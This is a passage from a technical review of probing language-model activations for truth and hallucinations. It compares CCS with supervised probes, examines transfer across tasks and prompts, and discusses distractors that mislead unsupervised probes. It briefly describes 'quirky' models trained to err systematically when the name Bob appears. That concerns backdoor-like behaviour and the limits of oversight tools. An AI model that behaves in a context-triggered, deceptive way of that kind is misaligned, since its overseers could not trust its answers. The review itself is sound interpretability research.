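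The experiments also differed in ways that favored Liu and colleagues. They trained on about seven times as many datasets as Azizian and colleagues, and their probes read from many places in the model at once instead of from one layer. Most importantly, Liu and colleagues used right and wrong answers supplied by the datasets or GPT-4, while Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers. Six datasets may be too few to cancel out what is peculiar to each. Orgad and colleagues suggest training on more diverse data, and cite Bürger and colleagues' success with varied statements.

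### Detecting claims that a source does not support

An earlier experiment had already raised the question of whether mixing tasks would help. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, studied tasks in which a model must base its text on a source in the prompt. LLaMA-2-13B summarized news articles, continued conversations using a given piece of knowledge, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Annotators marked any part of the text that the source did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true.

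The researchers trained probes to detect whether a response contained a hallucination. They measured success with F1, which is high only if a probe flags most of the hallucinations and few other responses. The table shows F1 for probes trained on the task they were tested on or on a mixture of the other two tasks, and for two baselines that do not use activations. One baseline flags responses at random, at whatever rate gives the highest F1, and the other uses the average log-probability of the model's output.

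| Test task | Random flagging | Output probabilities | Probe trained on the other two tasks | Probe trained on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Conversations | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

CH-Wang and colleagues describe this as a lack of generalization, which fits the results for restaurant descriptions but not for summaries, where the transferred probe's score fell by only 0.02. In all three tasks, though, the transferred probe scored close to the method based on output probabilities, much as Orgad and colleagues later found with questions.

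The worst result was an F1 of 0.06, for a probe trained only on summaries and tested on restaurant descriptions. About half of the descriptions contained hallucinations, so the probe most likely flagged almost none of them. F1 depends on the cut-off for flagging a description, so the probe might still have generally ranked descriptions with hallucinations above those without.

CH-Wang and colleagues also changed who wrote the text while keeping the task the same. They trained probes on human-written responses that annotators or researchers had made unfaithful by editing either the response or the source, then tested the probes on the model's own responses. F1 was 0.66 for summaries, 0.83 for conversations and 0.71 for restaurant descriptions. Probes trained on different tasks scored almost the same. Changing who wrote a text and what kinds of errors it contains can therefore lower a probe's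 score about as much as changing the task.

The researchers said this might be because each probe had learned quirks of its dataset, in which case training on a mixture of many tasks could reveal a consistent signal, or because there was no such signal to find. Azizian and colleagues present their own experiments as showing that mixtures do not reveal one, although they trained on only six datasets.

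Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, give an example of a probe learning a quirk of its dataset. They used RAGTruth, a collection of question answers, summaries and business descriptions written by models, in which annotators marked unsupported claims. For LLaMA-2-7B, a logistic regression probe reached an AUROC of 0.795 on the whole collection, but separate probes for the three tasks reached only 0.64 to 0.69. This is because 86% of the business descriptions contained hallucinations, compared with about half of the other responses. Labeling every business description as a hallucination and everything else as faithful gives an AUROC of 0.71. A probe can easily apply this rule because the prompts for business descriptions contain data in a distinctive format, which a linear probe detected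 perfectly.

When Dubanowska and colleagues tested the RAGTruth probe on answers to SQuAD questions, its AUROC fell to 0.514. SQuAD has only one task, so having learned to recognize business descriptions would not help a probe there. A probe trained only on RAGTruth's question answering did no better, at 0.509, although both datasets ask for answers based on a passage. This second result is harder to explain under the skill-specific view, because the skill appears to be the same.

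There are two reasons to be cautious about these low results. First, the researchers used the layer that worked best on RAGTruth as a whole, where the question-answering probe had an AUROC of only 0.57 on its own task, so it was already close to chance before being transferred. Second, their AUROC and recall figures for the transferred logistic regression probes agree to within 0.02, which suggests that they calculated AUROC from the probes' binary predictions rather than their scores. If so, a shift in the scores could produce an AUROC near 0.5 even if the ranking were preserved.

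### Rewording the text

All the failures so far involve a probe trained on one kind of text and tested on another. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) removes that mismatch by training and testing each probe on text altered in the same way. If such a probe fails, it can't be because it learned the wrong direction from a different kind of text.

The researchers started with true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset and question-and-answer pairs from MMLU, OpenBookQA (science questions) and TruthfulQA. They then added typing errors, negated the sentences, translated them into French and Spanish, or changed the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a low probability to the text.

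On the original statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96. As the text became less familiar, true and false items became harder to separate in all four datasets. The researchers summarized each decline as a slope, where a more negative slope means a faster decline. For the statements, the slope was −0.43 with a linear probe and −0.64 when they asked the model directly whether each statement was true. The decline was steepest for MMLU, at −1.76 with a nonlinear probe. MMLU's decline persisted when they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly.

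These results weaken Bao and colleagues' argument that capable models represent truth more consistently. Among the Llama models Haller and colleagues compared, larger ones were no more robust to rewording and may have been less so. But Bao and colleagues measured whether a probe trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones, which is a different test.

The results don't directly support the skill-specific view either, because recalling where Paris is takes the same skill with or without a typing error in the sentence. They suggest that the truth signal weakens when text looks unlike the model's training data. If a question followed by a bare "Yes" is less familiar to a model than a plain statement, truth may be harder to read from it even if the model represents truth along the same direction in both. A probe trained on such questions would then do badly on them too, whereas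 if the two tasks used separate directions, only a probe transferred from statements would.

### How much of this applies to yes/no questions

Haller and colleagues studied input truth. So did CH-Wang and colleagues with their edited texts, if "true" means that a source supports the text. All the other transfer results above concern output correctness. Moving a probe from factual statements to a model's own answers changes who wrote the text, the form of the answer and the role of difficulty at once. Moving it from statements to contrast pairs also changes the form of the text, but a researcher writes both, and every question appears with a right and a wrong answer.

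Difficulty may explain much of probes' failure to transfer between tasks. When a model makes a mistake, it may represent its wrong answer as true. Orgad and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Mistral 30 times which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the right answer, once. If the model represents "Caerleon" as correct, a perfect probe for what the model represents as true would classify it as true, and this would be scored as an error because the answer is labelled false. To predict such labels, a probe has to use other signs that the model is likely to be wrong. Those signs may well differ between tasks, because an obscure town and an ambiguous film review are difficult for different reasons.

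Orgad and colleagues' attempt to predict types of error on TriviaQA fits this explanation. Across the four models, probes could identify questions on which a model was uncertain and gave many different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90). They were much worse at identifying confident mistakes, where the model kept giving the same wrong answer (AUROC 0.59 to 0.67).

Much of the signal the probes used was also present before the model had written anything. A probe reading the end of the question reached 0.76 on TriviaQA and 0.96 on IMDB (see the earlier table). Orgad and colleagues think this signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question, but it could also reflect the answer the model is about to give.

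But difficulty can't explain everything the probes detected. When Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among 30 answers to the same question, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some types of error, including on questions the model mostly got wrong. All 30 answers were to the same question, so the probe must have distinguished the answers themselves. The researchers trained a separate probe for each task. Repeating the experiment with probes trained on other tasks would show whether the part of the signal that doesn't depend on difficulty transfers better than the rest.

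Burns and colleagues' results give some reason to expect probes to transfer between tasks when difficulty is ruled out as a cue. Their contrast pairs rule it out, and their CCS probes often transferred well between very different yes/no tasks. But other features of their tests, such as normalizing each dataset separately, also made transfer easier.

Even if the skill-specific view is right, it doesn't imply that statements and yes/no questions need different probes. The statement and the question about Paris both depend on recalling where the city is, so by Orgad and colleagues' own account, a probe should transfer between them, as it did between TriviaQA and Movies. Under this view, a probe trained on statements about cities should fail on a film review because the review requires a different skill. The probe should also fail on a statement about the review, such as "This review is positive.",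 even though it isn't a question.

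## The case that missing labels, not the task, make the difference

A statement about Paris and a yes/no question about Paris may need the same skill, but probes for statements are usually trained with labels, while CCS, the usual method for questions, is trained without them. Labels determine which difference between texts a probe learns. Without them, CCS can learn any feature that takes opposite values in the two texts of a contrast pair, since any such feature satisfies its losses. If there are several, CCS tends to learn the one along which the activations vary most. That may be truth, but it may also be the sentiment of an answer or the opinion of someone mentioned in the prompt.

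On this view, CCS should be as easy to mislead with statements as with questions, while a supervised probe trained on the same pairs should still find truth.

### Why the CCS losses cannot single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by answering according to any two-valued feature of a question, not only whether it concerns a European city, as in the earlier example. A probe would also have zero loss if it answered, with complete confidence, "Yes" to every question about a city whose name begins with "P" and "No" to every other question.

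They also proved that any probe, whatever its loss, has a counterpart with the same loss and any chosen set of answers. Replacing every probability *p* with 1 − *p* reverses a probe's answers without changing its loss, at least in the symmetric version of CCS. Making the replacement for a single question also leaves the loss unchanged, so one can reverse the answers to whichever questions one chooses.

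These proofs let the probe be any function of the text. A real CCS probe is linear and can use a feature on new questions only if the model's activations already combine that feature with the answer word, as in the region coordinate. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that training might not find the probes they describe, since their theorems prove only that such probes exist. The theorems do rule out the argument that a probe with a low CCS loss must have found truth because few other features could achieve one.

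The restriction to linear probes also limits training less than one might expect, because a linear probe can generally fit any pattern of answers if the training set has fewer texts than an activation has numbers. An online replication of CCS in 2023 found signs of such overfitting. On new texts, the loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is what a probe would get by giving every text a probability of 0.4. The probes often rated both answers to a question as likely, or both as unlikely. They were still accurate, because a CCS prediction is correct whenever the right answer scores higher than the wrong one.

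### What CCS finds when something else is more prominent

To see what CCS finds in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to three of Burns and colleagues' datasets. In one experiment, they used pairs of texts containing the same film review, followed by "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. They added "Banana" to both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to both texts for the rest. They then trained CCS 50 times on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, changing only the probe's starting weights.

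Without the extra words, the probes classified sentiment well. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the probes separated "Banana" reviews from "Shed" reviews perfectly. Two other unsupervised methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means, failed in the same way. PCA takes the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, and k-means sorts those differences into two groups.

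A word shared by both texts in a pair can mislead CCS, even though a probe that read only this word would give both texts the same probability. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that a model may represent the combination of the word and the answer along a separate direction. This combination takes opposite values within a pair, so CCS can use it.

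This experiment exaggerates the problem because the probe reads the last token, which in the altered prompts is the distracting word itself. The next experiment is fairer because the answer stays at the end. The prompt introduces Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gives her randomly chosen opinion of the review. Again, the unsupervised probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough in Chinchilla and T5. An instruction-tuned version of T5 was less affected, and the researchers used five mentions to get a clear effect.

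Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could have detected whether the text contained "positive" or "negative" twice or each word once, so the result doesn't show that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. The prompt also makes the error easy to make, because someone who always copies Alice would give her answer.

In a subtler version, the task is to choose the topic of a text. Earlier examples show Alice answering wrongly whenever the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism, but she gives no opinion on the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in any of the three models they tried, so it may depend heavily on the model.

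Farquhar and colleagues expect methods that follow CCS to have the same problem. A language model is likely to represent what various people believe, because this helps it predict what they write. A character's beliefs obey the same rules of consistency as the model's own, so adding more logical rules to the loss would not exclude the character's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that a model has so few truth-like features that researchers could list them all and pick out its own beliefs, given the number of political groups, cultures and famous people whose views appear in the training text.

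They also report that logistic regression worked well in all these experiments, which supports the idea that labels make the difference. But they measured its accuracy on its own training data, where a linear probe can succeed by overfitting. Laurito and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with separate training and test data. On Mistral-7B, logistic regression reached 94% with random words in the prompt and 85% with Alice's opinion, compared with 53% and 56% for CCS, so the information about sentiment was still available to a linear probe.

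Labels protect a probe only if the distraction is unrelated to truth. The researchers chose Alice's opinions at random, so her opinions did not predict which answers were right. If she had been right about 90% of the reviews, a supervised probe could have relied on her opinions too. Farquhar and colleagues add that supervised methods need labels for what the model knows, but people can only provide labels for what people know.

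### How CCS compares with random directions

Even on ordinary datasets, 50% is too low a baseline for CCS, because choosing the sign also raises the accuracy of random directions. Fry and colleagues' random directions averaged only seven points below CCS. The 2023 replication, which used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, also found that untrained probes were surprisingly accurate and that CCS did not beat them by a large margin.

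Comparing paired texts probably helps random directions too. The two texts in a pair are almost identical except for the answer, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the variation unrelated to the answer. If the activations differ strongly between right and wrong answers, many directions will pick up some of that difference.

The replication tested how many such directions there are by training CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Over 20 rounds, average accuracy fell only slightly for probes trained on several datasets at once. On UnifiedQA, it fell from 92% to 91% after the first round. A CCS probe with good accuracy may therefore have found just one of several directions that give similar accuracy.

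If the first direction points partly away from the true signal, some of the signal remains in perpendicular directions, where later rounds can use it, so the result doesn't mean the model has 20 representations of truth. In the same replication, removing the difference between the average activations of true and false texts reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%.

The result follows largely from the mathematics, so it doesn't show that both kinds of probe rely on one direction. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that if two groups have the same average activation, no linear predictor does better than a constant under any convex loss, including the one logistic regression uses. This would hold however many separate features the original difference contained.

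### Attempts to repair or check CCS

If CCS fails because of distracting features, one remedy is to remove them before training. Laurito and colleagues do this with a method they call cluster normalization. They average the two activations in each pair, which cancels whatever is opposite in the two texts, including truth, and use a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar averages. Within each group, they then subtract the group's average "Yes" activation from its "Yes" activations and its average "No" activation from its "No" activations, instead of using averages from the whole dataset.

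The earlier worked example shows why subtracting each group's average can succeed. In that example, the region coordinate was *d* for a question about a European city with "Yes" attached and −*d* with "No". In a group of only European cities, every "Yes" text has the value *d*, so subtracting the average of those texts leaves zero. The truth coordinate still varies after the subtraction, because "Yes" is right for some of these questions and wrong for others.

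The table gives the average accuracy (%) on Mistral-7B for film reviews with each distraction. Laurito and colleagues used cluster normalization only for training. They normalized the test data in the usual way so that the probes could work on texts from outside the original groups.

| Method | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94 | 85 |
| CCS | 53 | 56 |
| CCS with cluster normalization | 77 | 77 |
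| PCA | 51 | 68 |
| PCA with cluster normalization | 81 | 69 |

Cluster normalization recovers a good part of the lost accuracy, which is evidence that prominent features caused much of the loss. The evidence from Alice's opinion is less clear. Only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B predicted her opinion, although most no longer predicted the review's sentiment. In other models, her opinion often interfered with the probes, but less than Farquhar and colleagues reported.

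The method could remove truth along with the answer word. In the worked example, the fact coordinate is the same in both texts of a pair, so averaging doesn't cancel it. If the algorithm grouped questions by that coordinate, "Yes" would be right for every question in one group and wrong for every question in the other, so normalizing within the groups would remove truth too. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the averages contain no information about knowledge, and say this seems to hold in practice.

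Cluster normalization doesn't make CCS less sensitive to the wording of a prompt. Farquhar and colleagues found that unsupervised probes on Chinchilla did better on TruthfulQA when the prompt began with instructions to read each question literally and avoid common myths. They argued that such instructions shouldn't affect a method that detects what a model knows. Laurito and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral-7B with general claims, using a plain prompt, one with the instructions, and one that also attributed the answers to a Professor Smith. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

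| Method | Plain | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| CCS with cluster normalization | 65 | 74 | 76 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| PCA with cluster normalization | 66 | 79 | 79 |

The steady 81% for logistic regression suggests that a linear probe could find truth equally well under all three prompts. The prompt probably changed how prominent truth was. With the literal prompt, PCA came within two points of logistic regression despite being trained without labels, so missing labels can have little effect on accuracy when the prompt suits the method.

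Schouten and Bloem instead ask whether a dataset has one clear contrast or several. Their method finds the direction along which the product of the two texts' scores, averaged over all pairs, is most negative. The average is strongly negative if the two texts in a pair usually lie far apart on opposite sides of zero. The method then repeats the search among directions perpendicular to those already found. Unlike CCS, it has no random starting point. Each direction has a number, called an eigenvalue, that measures how strong the contrast is.

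The new method was almost exactly as accurate as CCS on datasets where CCS gave consistent results. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, CCS's accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 runs on Llama-2-7b, while the new method scored 82%. The new method's eigenvalues showed no single dominant contrast on SNLI, whereas one eigenvalue clearly stood out for Amazon reviews. CCS was generally least reliable on datasets with no dominant contrast.

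COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, contains a distraction that researchers did not add. The strongest direction predicted the right answer only 53% of the time. When Schouten and Bloem looked at the answers with extreme scores, they found that this direction followed sentiment. For example, it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs. So the model encoded something about the right answer, but less prominently than sentiment. Finding this out required labels, because the eigenvalues don't show which direction tracks truth and which tracks sentiment.

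Schouten and Bloem's results also count against the idea that CCS just finds whatever varies most. When they probed the final full stop instead of the answer word, PCA scored 51% on city statements and 53% on Amazon reviews, while the typical CCS probe scored 98% and 93%. The consistency loss can therefore help a great deal when the direction of greatest variation has nothing to do with truth. Farquhar and colleagues had found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracy alone would predict, and took this as evidence that the loss does little.

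*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* offers a check on CCS and doesn't try to make it more accurate. It uses pairs of claims with opposite meanings, one harmful and one safe, and attaches "Yes" and "No" to each. Once CCS has given the four texts their probabilities, the contradiction index is

CI = p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No).

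A probe that accepts the safe claim and rejects the harmful one has an index of 1 · 0 + 0 · 1 = 0. A probe that followed the topic instead would treat both claims alike, because they share a topic. It might give both "Yes" texts a probability of 1 and both "No" texts a probability of 0, for an index of 1. Its CCS loss would still be zero, so the index can detect a distraction that the loss does not.

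But this score can't expose every distraction. If all the safe claims were negations, a probe that accepted every sentence containing "not" and rejected all others would also score 0. The researchers therefore replaced "not" with a meaningless string of letters. Scores got worse in models that had treated opposite claims consistently, which suggests that those models were responding to more than an extra word.

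### Supervised probes and CCS on the same statements

All of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments used questions with answers. To test whether missing labels matter for statements too, Marks and Tegmark trained CCS on pairs of opposite statements, such as a claim about a city and its negation, and supervised probes on the same statements. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, CCS generalized to other datasets about as well as logistic regression and mass-mean probes. In the smallest model, LLaMA-2-7B, CCS and logistic regression did better than mass-mean probes.

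The probes differed more in how their directions affected the model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary statements. Marks and Tegmark call their score for this, introduced earlier, the normalized indirect effect. They calculate it from the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", before and after adding the probe's direction to the activations for false statements or subtracting it for true ones. The effect for false statements is

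(average after the change − average before) / (average for true statements − average for false statements).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the difference in probabilities averages 0.5 for true statements and −0.3 for false ones, and that adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.1. The effect is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, meaning that the average for false statements moved halfway to the average for true ones. The table gives the measured effects for probes trained on statements and their opposites.

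| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Number comparisons | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Number comparisons | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
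| Number comparisons | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

In the 13B model, CCS had much weaker effects than mass-mean. Missing labels can't explain most of this gap by leading CCS to a worse direction, because logistic regression had the same labels as mass-mean and showed nearly the same gap. In either model, CCS's effects were never more than 0.06 below those of logistic regression. For the probes trained on cities, CCS's effect on true vocabulary statements in the 13B model was 0.21 larger than logistic regression's.

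Part of the gap may come from the size of the change to the activations. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's direction so that adding it to the average false statement's activation would raise the probe's score to that of the average true statement. The length of this step is the length of the mean difference multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the probe's direction and the mean difference. The mass-mean probe points along the mean difference, so its step is the longest possible. At an angle of 60 degrees, the step is half as long. The measured effects therefore depend on both the direction and the length of the step, and a comparison using steps of equal length would separate the two.

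These statements also suited CCS. Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets to vary little except in truth, so truth was likely to be the most prominent contrast. Bürger and colleagues used a wider range of topics and found a larger gap between CCS and logistic regression. CCS averaged 84.8% on unseen topics, about ten points lower. Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes, which mostly detected the word "not", scored no more than 57%. All three studies used the task of judging statements, so CCS can succeed or fail on statements just as it can on questions.

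### Holding the task fixed on questions

In an online experiment with Llama 2 70B, CCS missed a direction it could have used. The prompts used TruthfulQA questions and asked whether a single answer was correct, whether both of two answers were correct, or whether either of two answers was correct. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for probes trained and tested on the same kind of prompt.

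| Prompt | Random direction | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 60 | 76 | 98 |
| Both answers | 58 | 62 | 97 |
| Either answer | 56 | 62 | 97 |

CCS barely beat random directions on the compound prompts. When tested on prompts about both answers, CCS probes trained on single answers reached 75%, while those trained on the same kind of prompt reached only 62%. A better direction therefore existed, but CCS didn't find it when trained on the compound prompts. In Llama 3 70B, CCS reached about 75% on prompts about both answers whichever kind of prompt it was trained on. Prompts with "or" remained difficult, which may be partly because "or" can mean either "one or both" or "exactly one".

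Missing labels made much less difference in a test where supervised probes also did poorly. In 2023, Mallen and Belrose introduced "quirky" models that answer truthfully when the name Alice appears in the prompt and make systematic errors when the name Bob appears. Researchers can train a probe on easy questions in Alice's contexts and test whether it identifies the right answers to hard questions in Bob's. This comes close to the use Burns and colleagues proposed for CCS, because the model's output is wrong and the questions are harder than those in the training data.

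The research group EleutherAI used 12 such models to compare a supervised mean-difference probe with a PCA probe that uses contrast pairs and needs labels only to choose the sign. Averaged over all layers, the supervised probe had an AUROC of 0.63 and the PCA probe 0.61. EleutherAI also combined labels, variation, consistency and agreement between paraphrases in different proportions. The best combinations reached only 0.65, and all of them rewarded directions with large variation and gave no weight to consistency. Rewarding variation helped about as much as adding labels did. Rewarding consistency lowered the scores, and adding a reward for variation only partly offset the loss.

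These results suggest that labels from easy questions in truthful contexts do little to help a probe with hard questions in untruthful ones. However, EleutherAI considered the project's experiments largely unsuccessful, and the probes read the attached answer, a position where the models had received no fine-tuning. Both scores were also low enough that a real advantage for supervision could have been hard to see. The test was made easier for the unsupervised probe by training it only on Alice's contexts, so it couldn't learn to track Bob's errors the way CCS tracked Alice's opinions in the film reviews.

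### The four combinations of labels and task

We can now fill in the earlier table of labels and tasks with these results. The percentages are accuracies. The figures for Marks and Tegmark are the effects of the city probes in LLaMA-2-13B, first for false statements and then for true ones.

| | Statements | Questions with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truth labels | Bürger and colleagues: 94.6%<br>Marks and Tegmark: 0.33 and 0.52 | Burns and colleagues: 83.7%<br>Laurito and colleagues, random words: 94% |
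| No truth labels | Bürger and colleagues: 84.8%<br>Marks and Tegmark: 0.31 and 0.73 | Burns and colleagues: 71.2%<br>Laurito and colleagues, random words: 53%, or 77% with cluster normalization |

The supervised probes all use logistic regression, and the unsupervised ones use CCS. Each column compares probes from the same experiment. Removing the labels lowered scores by about 10 points on Bürger and colleagues' statements and 12.5 on Burns and colleagues' questions. These similar drops hint that missing labels, not the task, make the difference, but they come from different models, and only Bürger and colleagues tested their probes on unfamiliar topics. The 41-point drop with random words shows that the effect of removing labels depends heavily on what else varies in the data.

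Comparisons across a row are less informative because the researchers, models and subject matter change along with the task. Schouten and Bloem provide the best comparison for the bottom row, since they used CCS on both kinds of data at the same layer of Llama-2-7b. When the probe read the answer word, accuracy was 99% or more on all three datasets of simple facts, but ranged from 54% to 93% on the six other datasets. The simple facts were easier for the model and had fewer competing contrasts, but without supervised scores on the same data, we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

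None of these experiments trains CCS on yes/no questions and a supervised probe on statements in the same model, then tests each probe on the other's task. A full comparison would also train a supervised probe on the questions and CCS on the statements, ideally using the same facts in both tasks. If missing labels are responsible, the two supervised probes should have similar directions and work on each other's tasks, and the CCS probes should differ from them when the paired texts contain a more prominent contrast than truth. If the task is responsible, the two probes trained on questions should resemble each other more than either resembles the probes trained on statements. Repeating the comparison with a random opinion added to every text would show whether the CCS probes change direction while the supervised probes keep theirs.

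## Whether asking the model to judge a statement changes what it encodes

Given "The city of Paris is in France.", a model only has to predict what text comes next, while the question "Is the city of Paris in France?" calls for a judgment. If a model works out whether a claim is true only when a prompt calls for a judgment, probes trained on statements and probes trained on questions could find different directions, even with the same facts and labels.

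### Why a model might encode truth unasked

Probes do well on bare statements, so something must lead models to separate true statements from false ones without being asked to judge them. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that this happens because, in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. A writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that encodes the first claim as false can better predict the second.

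They looked for this pattern in news articles in which annotators had marked events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2.1% of the event mentions were labeled "certainly false". If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both have this label 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.090%. The evidence is indirect, because the labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, and a sentence that denies an event can be true.

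To study the effect on training, Ravfogel and colleagues gave small models artificial texts containing two facts each. Both facts were correct with probability ρ, and otherwise random attributes replaced the correct ones. A model that can tell from the first fact which kind of text it is reading saves, on average,

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second (assuming many possible attributes). The saving is 1 bit when half the texts are correct and only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the models learned to separate true from false along a direction, though slowly. They memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and the truth direction appeared after about 7,500.

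In the simplest version of the model, the direction comes from comparing the attribute the model predicts from a sentence's subject with the attribute in the text. The two largely cancel if they match and leave a larger remainder if they don't. A normalization step turns this difference in size into a difference that a linear probe can read.

Llama-3-8B behaved as the hypothesis predicts. It gave the correct language in a sentence about which language a person spoke a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding the difference between the average true and false activations at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again. Ravfogel and colleagues don't expect a real model to use exactly the same mechanism as their small one, where "true" only means most frequent in the training data. But their experiments give a reason for a model to encode something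 like truth while it is only predicting text.

### Where a model summarizes a statement and where it prepares an answer

Marks and Tegmark's swapping experiment shows how this encoding might relate to an explicit judgment. Their prompt contained two statements already marked "TRUE" or "FALSE", then the claim about Chicago, then the words "This statement is:". The activations at the city's name and at the end of the claim influenced the model's verdict, and so did a later group of activations. When the researchers applied the model's final output step directly to this later group, the top-ranked words included "true", "True" and "TRUE". The later group therefore encodes the word the model is about to produce, whereas the activations at the end of the claim seem to summarize the claim.

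The summary can't depend on the words "This statement is:", because they come after it. It could depend on the two marked examples, which signal that a verdict will follow. But Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on statements without such examples, and moving activations along the resulting directions still changed the model's verdicts when a prompt asked for one. So at least part of what the model encodes when it only reads a statement affects how it judges one.

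LLaMA-2-70B showed a summary at the full stop for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish vocabulary, so a probe at the full stop may miss some of what a larger model uses.

In the yes/no task, probes usually read the activation at an answer word that a researcher has attached. By then the model has passed the point where it would prepare an answer, so the activation can draw on the earlier summary, the answer the model was preparing, and the attached word. If the model makes the kind of comparison Ravfogel and colleagues describe, the activation at "Yes" could record whether the model expected "Yes". They did not test answers to questions, so this link between the two tasks is only a possibility.

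### Adding an instruction to a statement

Poulis and colleagues measured the effect of asking more directly by training one probe on bare statements and another on the same statements with "Is the following correct?" in front and "Answer:" at the end. Each probe reads the final token, which is the full stop for the bare statements and the colon after "Answer" for the others.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions had low cosine similarity in the early and middle layers on every task. They were almost perpendicular for statements about cities, their negations, and pairs of city statements joined with "and". On arithmetic and counting tasks, the directions became more similar in the last layers.

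The wording of the instruction mattered much less. Poulis and colleagues also tried asking whether the statement was true or false, and whether the model was able to evaluate it. Any two of these prompts produced similar directions, although they called for different answer words. By contrast, Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, looked for a direction for whether a model is being evaluated, and found an average cosine similarity of only about 0.37 between directions from differently worded prompts. But all of Poulis and colleagues' instructed prompts ended in "Answer:", which may account for some of the similarity they found.

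Probes trained on bare statements did not transfer reliably to the instructed versions. For city statements and their negations, AUROC dropped sharply at some layers but not at others, so a probe could sometimes work on both prompts even though the directions for the two prompts were nearly perpendicular. For counting statements, AUROC dropped sharply throughout. Arithmetic probes lost less. Their largest drop was on one-operation sums at layer 12, where the probe reached only about 0.65 even on bare sums, the format it was trained on.

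By contrast, instructions improved transfer from sums to simple statements about cities. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation sums without an instruction averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on the three simple kinds of city statement. Adding an instruction to both training and test prompts raised this to 1.0. Probes trained on two-operation sums improved more, from weak transfer to an AUROC of 0.96. Three-operation sums showed the same pattern except with the instruction "Is the following correct?", where the probe reached only 0.59 even on three-operation sums. Transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed poor with every prompt.

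An instruction can therefore make a probe trained on one prompt fail on another while making probes for different subjects more interchangeable. One explanation is that the model prepares to give a verdict at the end of every instructed prompt, whether the statement is about a city or a sum, but has no such common task at the end of a bare statement.

### Whether the instruction or the final token causes the change

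Poulis and colleagues ran several controls to find out which part of the prompt changes the direction. The table compares the direction from each control with the direction from the bare statement.

| Before the statement | After it | Similarity to the bare statement's direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Low |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer." | Low |
| "Is the following correct?" | Nothing | High |
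| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | Low in most layers, but higher than with the instructions |
| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Low in most layers, but higher than with the instructions |

Replacing the colon with a full stop made almost no difference, so the punctuation mark itself can't explain the result. Removing the word "Answer" brought the direction close to that of the bare statement, even though the question was still in the prompt. The probe then reads the statement's own full stop, where Marks and Tegmark found the summary. When the prompt ends with "Answer", the probe reads a position where the model may already be preparing its answer.

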